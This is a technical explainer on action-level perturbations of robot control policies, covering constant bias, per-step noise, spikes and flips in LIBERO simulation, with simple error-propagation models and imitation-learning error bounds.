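# Action-level perturbations of robot control policies: constant bias, sudden spikes and random flips as stress tests

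## From the policy's output to the moving arm, and where a perturbation enters

An action-level perturbation is a change to a robot's command after the control program issues it and before the motors act on it. For example, the program might command a move of two centimetres to the left, but the arm receives a command to move two and a half centimetres to the left, or five to the right. Researchers make these changes deliberately, mostly in simulation, to measure how much error in its movements a robot can tolerate before it can no longer finish its tasks.

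The programs under test are learned policies, which map what the robot observes to what it should do next. In current manipulation research, these policies are neural networks, most of them trained by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment is close to the person's command. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write its objective as a sum, over all recorded steps, of the mismatch between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The sum does not include what happens after a wrong command, because the robot does not move during training.

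A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot recordings. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely used open-source example with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes.

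### One control step

Take a robot arm at a table, with the instruction to pick up the black bowl that stands between a plate and a ramekin and to put it on the plate. At each step the policy receives the instruction and between one and three camera images, in some models together with readings of the arm's own position. It outputs seven numbers:

$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ r_x,\ r_y,\ r_z,\ g), \qquad \text{each between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

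The first three numbers specify the gripper's displacement along the x, y and z axes, the next three specify its rotation, and the last controls the fingers. In the convention of *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), $g=-1$ opens the gripper and $g=+1$ closes it. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) gives the scale for the other six numbers, where a value of 1 means 5 centimetres of displacement or 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of rotation. A value of 0.4 for the first number is therefore a command to move 2 centimetres along the x axis.

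Models produce the seven numbers in different ways. π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, produces continuous values by flow matching, in which the network starts from random noise and gradually moves it towards a plausible action (*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking*, 2026). OpenVLA divides each component's range into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts the next word. These bins cover only the span between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the actions in its training data, so the model cannot output anything more extreme. A perturbation in a stress test can exceed that range, so the arm may receive a command that the policy could never have issued.

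The seven numbers then go to the controller, which is conventional software with no learned components. LIBERO, the simulation benchmark used in much of this research, is built on the simulator robosuite. *robosuite* (2020) describes a controller that by default treats an action as a change from the arm's current state and computes the joint torques that would move the gripper by that amount. *Controllers / Action Spaces*, part of the documentation for the simulator ManiSkill, describes a controller that instead converts the requested displacement into target joint angles and drives the motors towards them.

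Controllers run much faster than policies. On the physical arm in *FurnitureBench* (2023), a new command arrives 10 times a second, while the controller recomputes the torques 1,000 times a second. *Metric-VLA* (2026), whose simulated tasks extend LIBERO, runs the arm at 20 commands a second, so each action controls the arm for a twentieth of a second. Then the cameras deliver new images, and the loop starts again.

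The controller measures each displacement from the arm's current position, so an error at one step leaves the arm in the wrong place. The error persists unless the policy, given the new image, issues a command that corrects it.

The other property is a safety limit. According to robosuite's documentation, the controller clips each action to the permitted range before rescaling it. A single step in LIBERO therefore cannot command more than 5 centimetres of movement along any axis, however large the perturbation. *FreeSpeed* (2026), a study of running robot policies faster than their demonstrations, notes that the controller clips each component separately, which can change the direction of a movement as well as its size. In those experiments the limit hardly affected the policies' actions at normal speed, so in an ordinary test clipping should matter mainly for large perturbations. Physical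 robots have similar limits, often tighter. The real arm in *FreeSpeed* could move at most 35 millimetres per step along each axis.

The loop described so far produces one action per set of images. Many newer policies instead predict an action chunk, a run of consecutive actions, and the robot executes some or all of it before the policy reads the cameras again. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Selective Robotic Disassembly* (2025) contrasts OpenVLA, which generates one action at a time, with its successor OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts and executes a sequence. Chunks make control smoother and faster, but they also delay the policy's response to a wrong movement. If a perturbation hits the second action in a chunk of eight and the robot executes the whole chunk, the policy can't compute a new action until the remaining six have run.

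### LIBERO and the success rate

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning: whether a robot that learns one task after another gets better at new ones and can still do the old ones. Robustness researchers also use it because it offers fixed tasks, a standard arm (a simulated Franka Emika Panda with seven joints) and 50 human demonstrations per task.

The full benchmark has 130 tasks in four suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate in a scene with two bowls that differ only in location. LIBERO-Object changes the object the robot must pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their places fixed and changes what the robot must do with them. These three suites have ten tasks each. The fourth, LIBERO-100, mixes all of these variations and has 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. Papers on VLAs, such as *Chain of World* (2026), now usually treat the ten long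 tasks as the fourth suite and call it LIBERO-Long, so "the four suites" generally means those 40 tasks.

Each task has a goal written as a set of logical conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". A computer checks these conditions, and the episode ends in success once all of them hold at the same time. The success rate, which is the share of episodes that end this way, is a coarse measure. An arm that closes its fingers five millimetres beside the bowl scores zero, just like an arm that sweeps the bowl off the table, and an arm that shakes all the way to the plate scores the same as one that moves smoothly. A perturbation can therefore degrade the movement considerably before the success rate changes.

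### The perturbations defined

The commanded action $a_t$ is the policy's output at step $t$, and the executed action $\hat a_t$ is the one that reaches the controller. An action-level perturbation is any rule that turns $a_t$ into $\hat a_t$. Robust Gymnasium, a toolkit for testing learning agents under disturbance, expresses the same idea in general form as an *Action Disruptor*, a function $D_a$ that takes the agent's chosen action and returns a different one for the environment to execute.

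*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the most systematic set of such rules for VLAs, with five perturbations: action bias, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, sudden spikes and random flips. The table adds the sign flip and gives the effect of each on a single component whose commanded value is 0.4, or 20 millimetres.

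| Perturbation | Executed value of component $i$ at step $t$ | If the commanded value is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | $a_{t,i} + b$, with the same $b$ at every step | 0.43 every time, for $b = 0.03$ |
| Uniform per-step noise | $a_{t,i} + \epsilon$, with a fresh $\epsilon$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ | somewhere from 0.36 to 0.44, for $\sigma = 0.04$ |
| Gaussian per-step noise | $a_{t,i} + \epsilon$, with a fresh $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ | within $\sigma$ of 0.4 about two times in three |
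| Sudden spike | $a_{t,i} \pm \sigma$ with probability $p$, otherwise unchanged | 1.4 (clipped to 1) or −0.6, for $\sigma = 1$ |
| Extreme-value flip | $1$ or $-1$ with probability $p$, otherwise unchanged | 1 or −1 |
| Sign flip | $-a_{t,i}$ | −0.4 |

Guo and colleagues add the same bias to all seven action components, so it affects translation, rotation and the gripper command at once. A small offset makes little difference to a gripper command already at −1 or +1, but a flip can turn "close" into "open" while the bowl is in the air.

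Per-step noise averages out to zero over many steps, whereas a bias pushes the action the same way each time. A perturbation can also combine the two. The sample code in the Robust Gymnasium documentation draws one random number from a normal distribution and adds it to the whole action, and the user can give that distribution a nonzero mean, which produces a bias with noise on top. All components of the action shift by the same amount, whereas Guo and colleagues draw a separate value for each.

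As printed, their spike formula can only push a component upwards. It draws a random number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 for each component, adds a spike if $|\xi| < p$, and gives the spike the sign of $\xi$, which is always positive. The spikes therefore shift the average action in one direction, much as a bias does. The absolute-value bars suggest that the intended interval was −1 to 1, which would make upward and downward spikes equally likely. Anyone who repeats the test has to choose between these two versions.

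The "random flips" of Guo and colleagues replace a component "with extreme values" rather than reversing its sign. The first case of their formula sets the component to 1, and the plural "values" implies that −1 occurs too, as in the table. When the command is small, this causes a much larger error than a sign flip would. A component of 0.02, a one-millimetre adjustment just above the bowl, becomes −0.02 under a sign flip, and the arm ends up two millimetres from where it should be. Under an extreme-value flip, the same component becomes a movement of 5 centimetres. Near the end of the range, the sign flip can cause the larger error. At 0.9, it produces an error of 1.8, while replacing the component with 1 produces an error of only 0.1.

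Guo and colleagues express an offset as a percentage of the full range, which runs from −1 to 1 and so is 2 wide; an offset of 0.05 is therefore 2.5%. The effect of an offset also depends on where the tester adds it. Many policies work internally with normalised actions, which the software converts back to the controller's units at the end; *PhaseLoRA* describes such a conversion for LIBERO. If the conversion stretches or shrinks the range, adding an offset of 0.05 before it produces a different perturbation from adding the same offset after it.

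### Other ways for a movement to go wrong

A shove can throw an arm off course just as a spike can, but it enters at a different point. Guo and colleagues count external force as a change in the environment and test it separately, applying 200 newtons along one axis, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, for about five steps at a time. During a shove, the controller still has the right target, so its fast feedback loop produces torques that work against the disturbance. The loop can't correct an action-level perturbation because the target itself is wrong, and the controller drives the arm there as accurately as it can.

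Image-level perturbations enter at the opposite end of the loop. They add noise to the camera image, shift it or blank out pixels. The policy computes a different command from the altered image, and the arm executes that command exactly. An action-level perturbation leaves the images accurate. The next image shows the arm's actual position, so the policy has the information it would need to correct the error. But it may not have learned to use that information, particularly if it was trained by imitation.

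A policy can also make errors without any external perturbation. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* (2026) reports that in VLAs that generate actions from random noise, the actions lean systematically in whatever direction the starting noise leaned. At the motors this may look like a small bias, but it arises inside the policy and is part of the commanded action. A stress test therefore adds its perturbation on top of any such error already present.

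The last distinction is between perturbing a policy's output and adding noise to its training data, which are described in almost the same terms. *Reshaping Action Error Distributions for Reliable Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term "action-level noise" and includes an impulse type with rare, extreme outliers, a description that would also fit a sudden spike. But this noise corrupts the recorded actions from which the policy learns. The experiment measures how well training copes with bad examples, so a good result is no evidence that the trained robot can handle a bad command during a task.

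### Fault, attack or stress test

The same formula can describe a hardware fault, an attack or a stress test. Consider a spike of size 1 in one component out of twenty. As a fault model, it implies that some real arms have commands that go wrong in about this way and about this often. As an attack, it assumes that someone can write to the link between the computer that runs the policy and the controller. As a stress test, it assumes nothing about causes. The tester increases the perturbation until the policy fails and compares policies by how much they withstood.

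The evidence needed to justify a perturbation depends on whether it is meant as a fault model, an attack or a stress test. A fault model needs failure records from real arms to justify its numbers. An attack needs a demonstration that someone can access the command channel. It also needs a reason for the size limit, since an intruder with full access could replace the policy's action entirely. The usual reason is that small changes are harder to notice. A stress test needs neither kind of evidence, only the same level of perturbation for every policy, but its success rates don't predict how often a robot will fail in a factory.

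Guo and colleagues present their perturbations as "uncertainties", not as attacks (though the word "threats" does slip into the appendix), and they tie each to a physical source. Bias stands for actuator wear, calibration drift and misaligned joint zero points, per-step noise for sensorimotor noise, spikes for surges in the control signal and mechanical shocks, flips for actuators that stick and slip or for flipped bits in communication. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, likewise list "actuation perturbations" among the unavoidable disturbances of deployment. (Guo and colleagues also call their training method RobustVLA; the two are separate works.)

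Some of these pairings fit better than others. A misaligned joint zero point shifts the gripper by an amount that depends on the arm's posture, but it does not add a new displacement at every step, as a constant bias does when commands are relative to the current position. The bit-flip comparison fits better. In the usual computer format for decimal numbers, an error in one of the high-order bits can turn 0.4 into a huge number, which the controller then clips to 1. An error in the bit that stores the sign gives −0.4, a sign flip. Communication faults could produce either error, although most links check for corrupted messages and discard them.

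The definition of robustness that Guo and colleagues use also goes with faults and not with attacks. Let $J(\pi, \omega)$ be how well policy $\pi$ does under perturbation $\omega$. They take the average over randomly drawn perturbations,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[J(\pi,\omega)\big], \qquad \text{where a test against an attacker would take} \qquad \min_{\omega} J(\pi,\omega).$$

An attacker would time a spike for the moment when the fingers are closing around the bowl, whereas faults from wear and electrical noise are not timed deliberately. A policy can score well on average and still score zero in the worst case, so a good score under random spikes is weak evidence that the policy can withstand deliberately timed ones.

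## What a simple calculation predicts for bias, spikes and flips

Guo and colleagues tested policies with a constant bias of 0.03 and with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten times as large. Which of the two pushes the arm further off course depends on how long the arm runs and how fast the policy corrects its errors, as a one-equation model shows.

Let $x_t$ be the arm's position error along one axis at step $t$, measured in units of the distance a full command moves the arm. The policy sees the error in the next camera image and removes a fraction $k$ of it, while the perturbation adds $d_t$:

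$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + d_t .$$

A policy with $k=0$ never corrects an error, and one with $k=1$ removes it in one step. The values of $k$ below are illustrative and were not measured from any policy. At 20 commands a second, a policy with $k=0.1$ halves an error in about a third of a second, and one with $k=0.02$ takes 1.7 seconds.

### Without correction, a small bias overtakes large noise

Set $k=0$. Every offset then stays in the error for good, so after $T$ steps a bias $b$ has moved the arm by $bT$. Independent random offsets partly cancel. Their variances add, not their sizes, so noise with standard deviation $s$ typically leaves the arm about $s\sqrt{T}$ from where it should be. Bias produces a drift and noise produces a random walk. The two distances are equal when

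$$bT = s\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad T = (s/b)^2 = (0.3/0.03)^2 = 100 .$$

The bias has moved the arm further than the noise only after step 100. LIBERO episodes often last longer than 100 steps. On ten of the short tasks, *FreeSpeed* reports an average of 154 steps for successful runs at normal speed, with task averages from 113 to 204. By step 154, the bias has moved the arm by 4.6 units and the noise by about 3.7.

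The same formula predicts that Guo and colleagues' uniform noise will have little effect. Offsets spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04 have a standard deviation of 0.023, so after 100 steps they typically move the arm by 0.23 units. The bias moves it by 3 units, even though it is smaller than the largest single offset in the uniform test.

RoboVerse, a project that reproduces LIBERO inside its own simulation platform, ran an experiment close to the $k=0$ case. It replayed the recorded actions of 380 human demonstrations with no policy reacting to the camera images. Even without an added perturbation, 65 replays failed, which RoboVerse attributes to small irreproducible differences in the simulation. On LIBERO-Object, 43 of 50 replays succeeded, compared with 37 of 50 on the ten long tasks. The model predicts a gap in this direction because uncorrected errors have more time to grow in a long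 task, but with only 50 replays each, the difference could easily be chance. Repeating the replay with a bias of 0.03 would show how much drift the tasks themselves tolerate.

These predictions assume that actions are displacements. Some policies instead output the position the gripper should reach. A constant bias then shifts every target by $b$, so the error stays at $b$ however long the episode lasts. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a trade-off in which displacements are easier to learn but can let noise, delays and tracking errors accumulate into drift.

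### With correction, the noise usually does more harm

Now let the policy correct. Under a constant bias the error grows until the correction $kx$ exactly cancels the new offset at each step:

$$x = (1-k)x + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{b}{k}.$$

The policy never removes this remainder, because with a smaller error it would correct less and the bias would win again. (A controller that also added up past errors could remove it, but a policy that reads only the current images keeps no such sum.) For noise, the variance $v$ settles in the same way:

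$$v = (1-k)^2 v + s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sqrt{v} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2k-k^2}} .$$

With $k=0.1$, the error from the bias of 0.03 settles at 0.3 units and the error from the noise of 0.3 settles at 0.69, so the noise now causes more than twice the error. Correction in effect erases whatever happened more than about $1/k = 10$ steps ago, and ten steps are too few for a bias to overtake noise ten times its size.

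Equating the two formulas gives the break-even point:

$$k = \frac{2b^2}{s^2+b^2} = \frac{0.0018}{0.0909} \approx 0.02 .$$

At that correction speed, the error settles at about 1.5 units under both the bias and the Gaussian noise. Only a policy that corrects more slowly would end up with a larger error from the bias. Guo and colleagues measured a somewhat lower success rate under the bias than under the noise, so either their policy corrects very slowly or success depends on more than the size of the error.

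A single spike of size 1 leaves an error of $(1-k)^t$ after $t$ further steps. With $k=0.1$, about a third of the error remains after ten steps and an eighth after twenty. With $k=0.02$, two thirds remains after twenty steps. A spike in mid-air should therefore do little harm to a policy that corrects quickly, but the same spike just before the fingers close leaves no time for correction.

Repeated spikes behave like noise. If a spike of size 1 occurs with probability 0.05 at each step, and is equally likely to be up or down, the root-mean-square disturbance is $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.22$ per step. At $k=0.1$ the resulting error is 0.51 units, less than under the Gaussian noise.

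The spike formula, as Guo and colleagues print it, only pushes upwards. Its average push of 0.05 per step acts as a constant bias, larger than the 0.03 in their bias test. At $k=0.1$, the error fluctuates by 0.5 around an average of 0.5. With no correction, the average error reaches 5 units after 100 steps.

### From command units to centimetres and degrees

robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, a page of the simulator's documentation, confirms the scaling of 5 centimetres or 0.5 radians per unit, and the default rate in robosuite's code is 20 commands a second. By that scaling, a bias of 0.03 shifts each command by 1.5 millimetres and 0.86 degrees, and 100 uncorrected steps would carry the arm 15 centimetres.

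The controller sets its target five centimetres away, but the arm doesn't get that far because it has only a twentieth of a second to move before the next command replaces the target. To convert real displacements into LIBERO commands, *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated one command unit at only 1.05 to 1.22 centimetres, depending on the axis.

The controller's own settings explain most of the difference. It behaves like a spring and a damper, with an acceleration of

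$$150\,(\text{target}-\text{position}) - 24.5\,(\text{velocity}).$$

The stiffness of 150 is robosuite's default, and 24.5 is the damping at which the arm settles as fast as possible without overshooting. Starting from rest, the arm covers 13% of the distance to its target in the first twentieth of a second. Then a new command arrives, and the controller sets a new target from the arm's current position. Under consecutive full commands, the arm gains speed until it covers 27% of the distance per step, or 1.3 centimetres. That is slightly above Chen and colleagues' figure, as expected if the arm in their data often starts and stops. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), which uses the same stiffness, reports that 5-centimetre movements settle in less than half a second, or ten control steps.

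A unit therefore produces about 1.1 centimetres of real travel. For rotation, the same control law gives about 7.6 degrees instead of the nominal 29. The table shows the converted results along one axis, with root-mean-square values for the random perturbations.

| Perturbation | No correction, after 100 steps | Settled error, $k=0.02$ | Settled error, $k=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias, 0.03 | 3.3 cm | 1.7 cm | 0.3 cm |
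| Uniform noise, ±0.04 | 0.3 cm | 0.1 cm | 0.06 cm |
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 3.3 cm | 1.7 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Spikes of size 1, up or down, $p=0.05$ | 2.5 cm | 1.2 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Spikes of size 1, upwards only, $p=0.05$ | 6.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.8 cm |

The bias turns the gripper by 23 degrees after 100 uncorrected steps, by 11 degrees at $k=0.02$ and by 2.3 degrees at $k=0.1$. The Gaussian noise again matches the bias in the first two cases and reaches 5.2 degrees in the third. Guo and colleagues perturb all the components at once, so the total distance from the intended position is $\sqrt{3}$ times the table's figures.

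Two errors of the same average size can have different consequences. The Panda's fingers open to about 8 centimetres, which leaves 1.5 centimetres on either side of an object 5 centimetres wide. At $k=0.02$ the bias holds the gripper 1.7 centimetres off centre, so it misses every time. Gaussian noise with the same root-mean-square error keeps the gripper within the margin about 63% of the time. At $k=0.1$ the bias causes no misses, while the noise causes one about 5% of the time. A bias therefore tends to produce all-or-nothing results, which may be another reason it did more damage than the noise in the LIBERO tests.

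Bias also changes the direction of slow movements more than fast ones. *FreeSpeed* notes that people who record demonstrations slow down and hesitate when they grasp and place objects, and policies learn to do the same. If the policy commands 0.8 in one direction and a bias adds 0.03 sideways, the arm heads 2 degrees off course. With a command of 0.1, the same bias sends it 17 degrees off, and these slow commands come during grasping and placing, which leave the least room for error.

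These distances don't carry over to other robots or simulators. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) describes simulated assembly tasks in which one unit is 0.02 metres or 0.097 radians, so a bias of 0.03 shifts each position command by 0.6 millimetres. In *GOTT* (2026), a study of robot hands, one unit is 0.008 metres, and the controller adds each displacement to the previous target instead of the arm's current position.

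That difference matters more than the scale. If each target is set relative to the previous one, a slow arm still catches up eventually, and a bias moves it the full nominal distance. robosuite also offers this mode, and its documentation recommends it for following a sequence of targets closely without lagging. In this mode, with LIBERO's scaling, the uncorrected bias would move the arm 15 centimetres in 100 steps, over four times as far as in the table.

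Real arms also add their own errors. *Polybot* (2023) plots the gap between commanded and achieved displacement for three physical arms. The gap was largest on the WidowX, followed by the Sawyer and the Franka, and it varied widely from step to step.

### Flips

A sign flip turns a correction of $-kx$ into $+kx$, which moves the arm further from where it should be. When each step has an independent chance $p$ of such a flip, the average error follows

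$$x_{t+1} = \big[1-k(1-2p)\big]\,x_t .$$

Flips only slow the correction. At $p=0.05$, a $k$ of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and the time to halve an error goes from 6.6 steps to 7.3. Flips also reverse some of the movement towards the goal, so the arm makes 10% less progress per step on average. Neither effect should make the task fail, unless a flip comes at a delicate moment.

If an axis is permanently reversed, for example by a wiring or configuration mistake, the equation becomes $x_{t+1}=(1+k)x_t$ and the policy's corrections increase the error. A policy that normally corrects errors faster has a larger $k$, so its error grows faster under reversal. At $k=0.1$ the error doubles about every seven steps, so a deviation of 1 millimetre would pass 5 centimetres in about two seconds.

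When the command is close to zero, an extreme-value flip is the same as a spike of size 1, with a root-mean-square error of 0.22 at $p=0.05$. For a command $a$, the flip's mean-square error per step is $p(1+a^2)$, so at $a=0.4$ the root-mean-square error rises only to 0.24. The model therefore predicts that flips and spikes do nearly equal damage, and Guo and colleagues' success rates under the two differ by only about one percentage point.

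Five per cent sounds rare, but it applies to each of the seven components separately. The chance that at least one of them is hit in a given step is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30 .$$

In an episode of 154 steps, the gripper command alone is hit about eight times. Spikes and flips should affect the gripper differently. When it is holding a bowl, its command is +1. An upward spike has no effect after clipping, and a downward spike gives 0, halfway between "open" and "close", but a flip to −1 is a full command to open. If flips to either extreme are equally likely, the gripper has a 64% chance of receiving at least one full command to open while the arm carries the bowl for two seconds.

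Flips did no more damage than spikes in practice, so these commands to open the gripper seem to do little harm. One likely reason is that each lasts only a twentieth of a second, and the next command closes the fingers before they have opened far. It is also possible that few of the flips opened the gripper at all, because the first case of the published formula sets a component to 1, which means "close".

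A small bias can also affect the gripper, depending on the interface. On the physical arm in *FurnitureBench*, the gripper ignores any command smaller than 0.019 in absolute value, which keeps it from opening and closing repeatedly. A bias of 0.03 exceeds this threshold, so it would turn a command of 0, which leaves the fingers as they are, into a command to close.

### Long chunks let a bias build up

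The equation so far assumes that the policy looks at the cameras before every action. A policy that executes a chunk of $H$ actions can respond only to the error it saw at the start. Suppose it plans the same gradual correction as before, a fraction $k$ per step, but knows nothing of the offsets that arrive while the chunk runs. From the start of one chunk to the start of the next, the error under a bias becomes

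$$X' = (1-k)^H X + Hb, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad X = \frac{Hb}{1-(1-k)^H}.$$

For noise, the settled value is $s\sqrt{H/(1-(1-k)^{2H})}$. With $k=0.1$ and the same sizes as before, the errors at the end of a chunk are as follows.

| Actions executed before the next look | Bias of 0.03 | Gaussian noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 5 | 0.4 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 8 | 0.5 cm | 1.0 cm |
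| 32 | 1.1 cm | 1.9 cm |

Chunks of five or eight actions add little error. Chen and colleagues use these lengths on variants of LIBERO, with eight actions for π0.5 (a successor of π0) and for another policy called QwenPI, and five for FastWAM. FastWAM predicts 32 actions at a time but executes only the first five, which by this calculation keeps the error from a bias at 0.4 centimetres instead of 1.1.

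The effect of chunking depends on the chunk's length relative to $1/k$, the number of steps the policy needs to correct an error even without chunking. With $k=0.02$, going from single actions to chunks of eight raises the settled error under a bias by only 7%. For a very long chunk, the correction hardly matters, and the error approaches $Hb$ for a bias and $s\sqrt{H}$ for noise, as in the uncorrected case, with the same crossover at 100 steps.

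Generating actions in chunks also gives some policies a bias of their own. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* traces this bias in noise-generated actions to the average of a chunk's starting noise. The noise has an expected value of zero, but a finite sample rarely averages exactly zero, and the whole chunk shifts in the direction of the sample's average. Across 64 noise samples and 120 scenes and instructions, the cosine similarity between the average noise and the shift (1 means the same direction) was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7.

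Such a lean lasts for one chunk, until the policy draws new noise. In the model, an offset of typical size $c$ that keeps its value for $H$ steps moves an uncorrected arm about $c\sqrt{HT}$ in $T$ steps, compared with $c\sqrt{T}$ if it changed at every step. With chunks of eight steps, the arm moves about 2.8 times as far. A perturbation's size per step is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know how long it keeps the same direction.

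### Where the model breaks down

Clipping turns some noise into bias. If the command is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the controller cuts off everything above 1 but lets the downward offsets through. The average offset is then −0.076, more than twice the size of the one in the bias test. This average offset always points towards zero, so it slows the arm down rather than pushing it sideways. Clipping also weakens spikes.

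The controller also smooths fast changes, which mostly makes the movement less jerky. Under the control law above, a one-step spike of 5 centimetres moves the arm 0.6 centimetres during its own step, another 0.6 in the next and a little over 0.1 in the one after. The total, 1.3 centimetres, equals the distance each full command adds during steady movement. The controller therefore reduces the lasting effect of spikes, noise and bias by the same factor, so smoothing doesn't change which of them moves the arm furthest in the long run. Controllers that interpolate between targets, as *FurnitureBench*'s does and robosuite's optionally can, spread a spike over more time.

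The model doesn't account for how robosuite sets rotation targets. RoboVerse found that robosuite sets a new target only when the rotation command isn't exactly zero. When the command is zero, the controller keeps the old target and turns the wrist back towards it after any disturbance. Even a tiny bias makes the command nonzero, which stops this correction.

The calculation also ignores contact with objects, which is a more serious omission. A downward bias can't move a gripper that already rests on the table, so the error stops growing and the gripper presses on the table instead. In LIBERO this force is limited, because each target is at most one command away from the arm's actual position. With *GOTT*'s convention, the target would move further below the table's surface at every step, and the controller would push harder until the target reached its limit.

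Contact can also make an error permanent. The model assumes that the arm can always return to its path and carry on as before. But if the gripper has knocked the bowl over, returning to the path no longer lets the robot grasp it in the usual way. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* gives the example of a cube that falls during stacking.

The uniform-noise test shows that the model is missing something else too. The model predicts that the arm will be only about 3 millimetres off after 100 steps, even with no correction, yet this noise lowered π0's success rate by about a third. If Guo and colleagues added the noise before the software converted the actions to the controller's units, the real offsets may have been larger than the model assumes. Alternatively, the policy may react badly to small deviations and add errors of its own.

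The second explanation contradicts the model's assumption that the policy removes the same fraction of any error, however large. Suppose the policy's correction never exceeds some amount $c$ per step, because the demonstrations contained only small corrections. If the bias $b$ is below $c$, the arm's error still settles at $b/k$. If it is above $c$, it exceeds the correction at every step, and the arm drifts away by $b-c$ per step. Near that threshold, a slightly larger bias would turn a harmless offset into a failed task. Failure would come sooner if the corrections grew weaker or pointed the wrong way at larger errors.

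## What imitation-learning theory says about recovery from a wrong action

A policy trained by imitation can learn to correct an error only from recordings in which someone corrects one. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe all of LIBERO's demonstrations as successful, so the gripper probably never strayed far from a sensible path in them. If a few spikes during a test leave the gripper four centimetres to one side of the bowl, the camera images are unlike any in the training data. The policy still outputs an action, but training did not constrain what that action should be.

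Distribution shift is this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a policy meets in use. It may explain the threshold at the end of the previous section. Human hands wobble, so the recordings include small corrections, and a policy trained on them may correct well within a narrow band around the demonstrated path but badly outside it.

### The quadratic bound and the linear one

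Count a step as a mistake if the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, and suppose that a bad step costs at most 1. Let $e$ be the policy's average chance of a mistake in the states that the demonstrator visits, which is roughly what training minimises. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length $T$:

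$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + eT^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a state the demonstrator would have reached and the error rate $e$ still applies. The chance of a first mistake during the episode is therefore at most $eT$. After that mistake no guarantee applies, and the policy may incur a loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by the largest possible loss gives the bound $eT^2$.

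An average short LIBERO task takes 154 steps. If a policy makes one mistake per thousand steps, the chance of any mistake during the task is at most 15.4%, and the bound is $0.154 \times 154 \approx 24$ bad steps. At one mistake per hundred steps, the bound is 237 bad steps, which is uninformative because the episode has only 154 steps. The bound is informative only when the mistake rate $e$ is below $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode.

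The problems that reach the bound are extreme. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the policy incurs the full cost $T$ with probability $eT$ and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator, which requires the mistakes to come right at the start. In a milder example from Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. One mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the numbers above, about 11 outputs are wrong.

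Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced the square with a linear bound by measuring the error rate somewhere else. Here $e$ is the chance of a mistake in the states that the learned policy itself visits. The bound also needs a number $u$, the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Then

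$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,eT .$$

The proof compares a series of episodes. The demonstrator controls all of the first. In the next, the policy controls one step and the demonstrator the rest, then the policy controls two steps, and so on until it controls all of them. Neighbouring episodes differ in who controls a single step, and that change adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up the $T$ differences gives the bound.

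With $e=0.001$ and $T=154$, the bound depends on $u$. If a mistake leads to one bad step, the bound is 0.15. If the demonstrator needs ten bad steps to recover, it is 1.5. If the mistake knocks the bowl off the table and nobody can recover, $u$ is 154 and the bound is 24 again. So the linear bound is an improvement only in tasks where recovery is possible.

To have a low error rate in the states it reaches on its own, a policy needs training labels for those states. Ross and colleagues collect them with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a policy on the demonstrations and runs it, and the demonstrator then gives the correct action for each state the policy reached. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains the policy again and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the dataset includes the states the policy tends to reach after its own mistakes and the actions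 that recover from them.

### What happens to the square when success is all that counts

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the classic bound for behavioural cloning as $R \cdot T \cdot e$ up to a constant, where $R$ is the largest total reward in an episode. If every step can earn 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$. LIBERO scores only whether an episode succeeds, so $R=1$ and the bound is linear in $T$ even for plain behavioural cloning.

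The first half of Ross and Bagnell's argument explains this. A policy succeeds as often as the demonstrator when it makes no mistake, and its chance of making any mistake in an episode is at most $eT$. Its success rate can therefore fall by at most $eT$, or 15.4 percentage points in the example. The 24 bad steps are about the same share of the 154 steps. The bound on total cost has a second factor of $T$ because it adds up the cost of every step in the episode.

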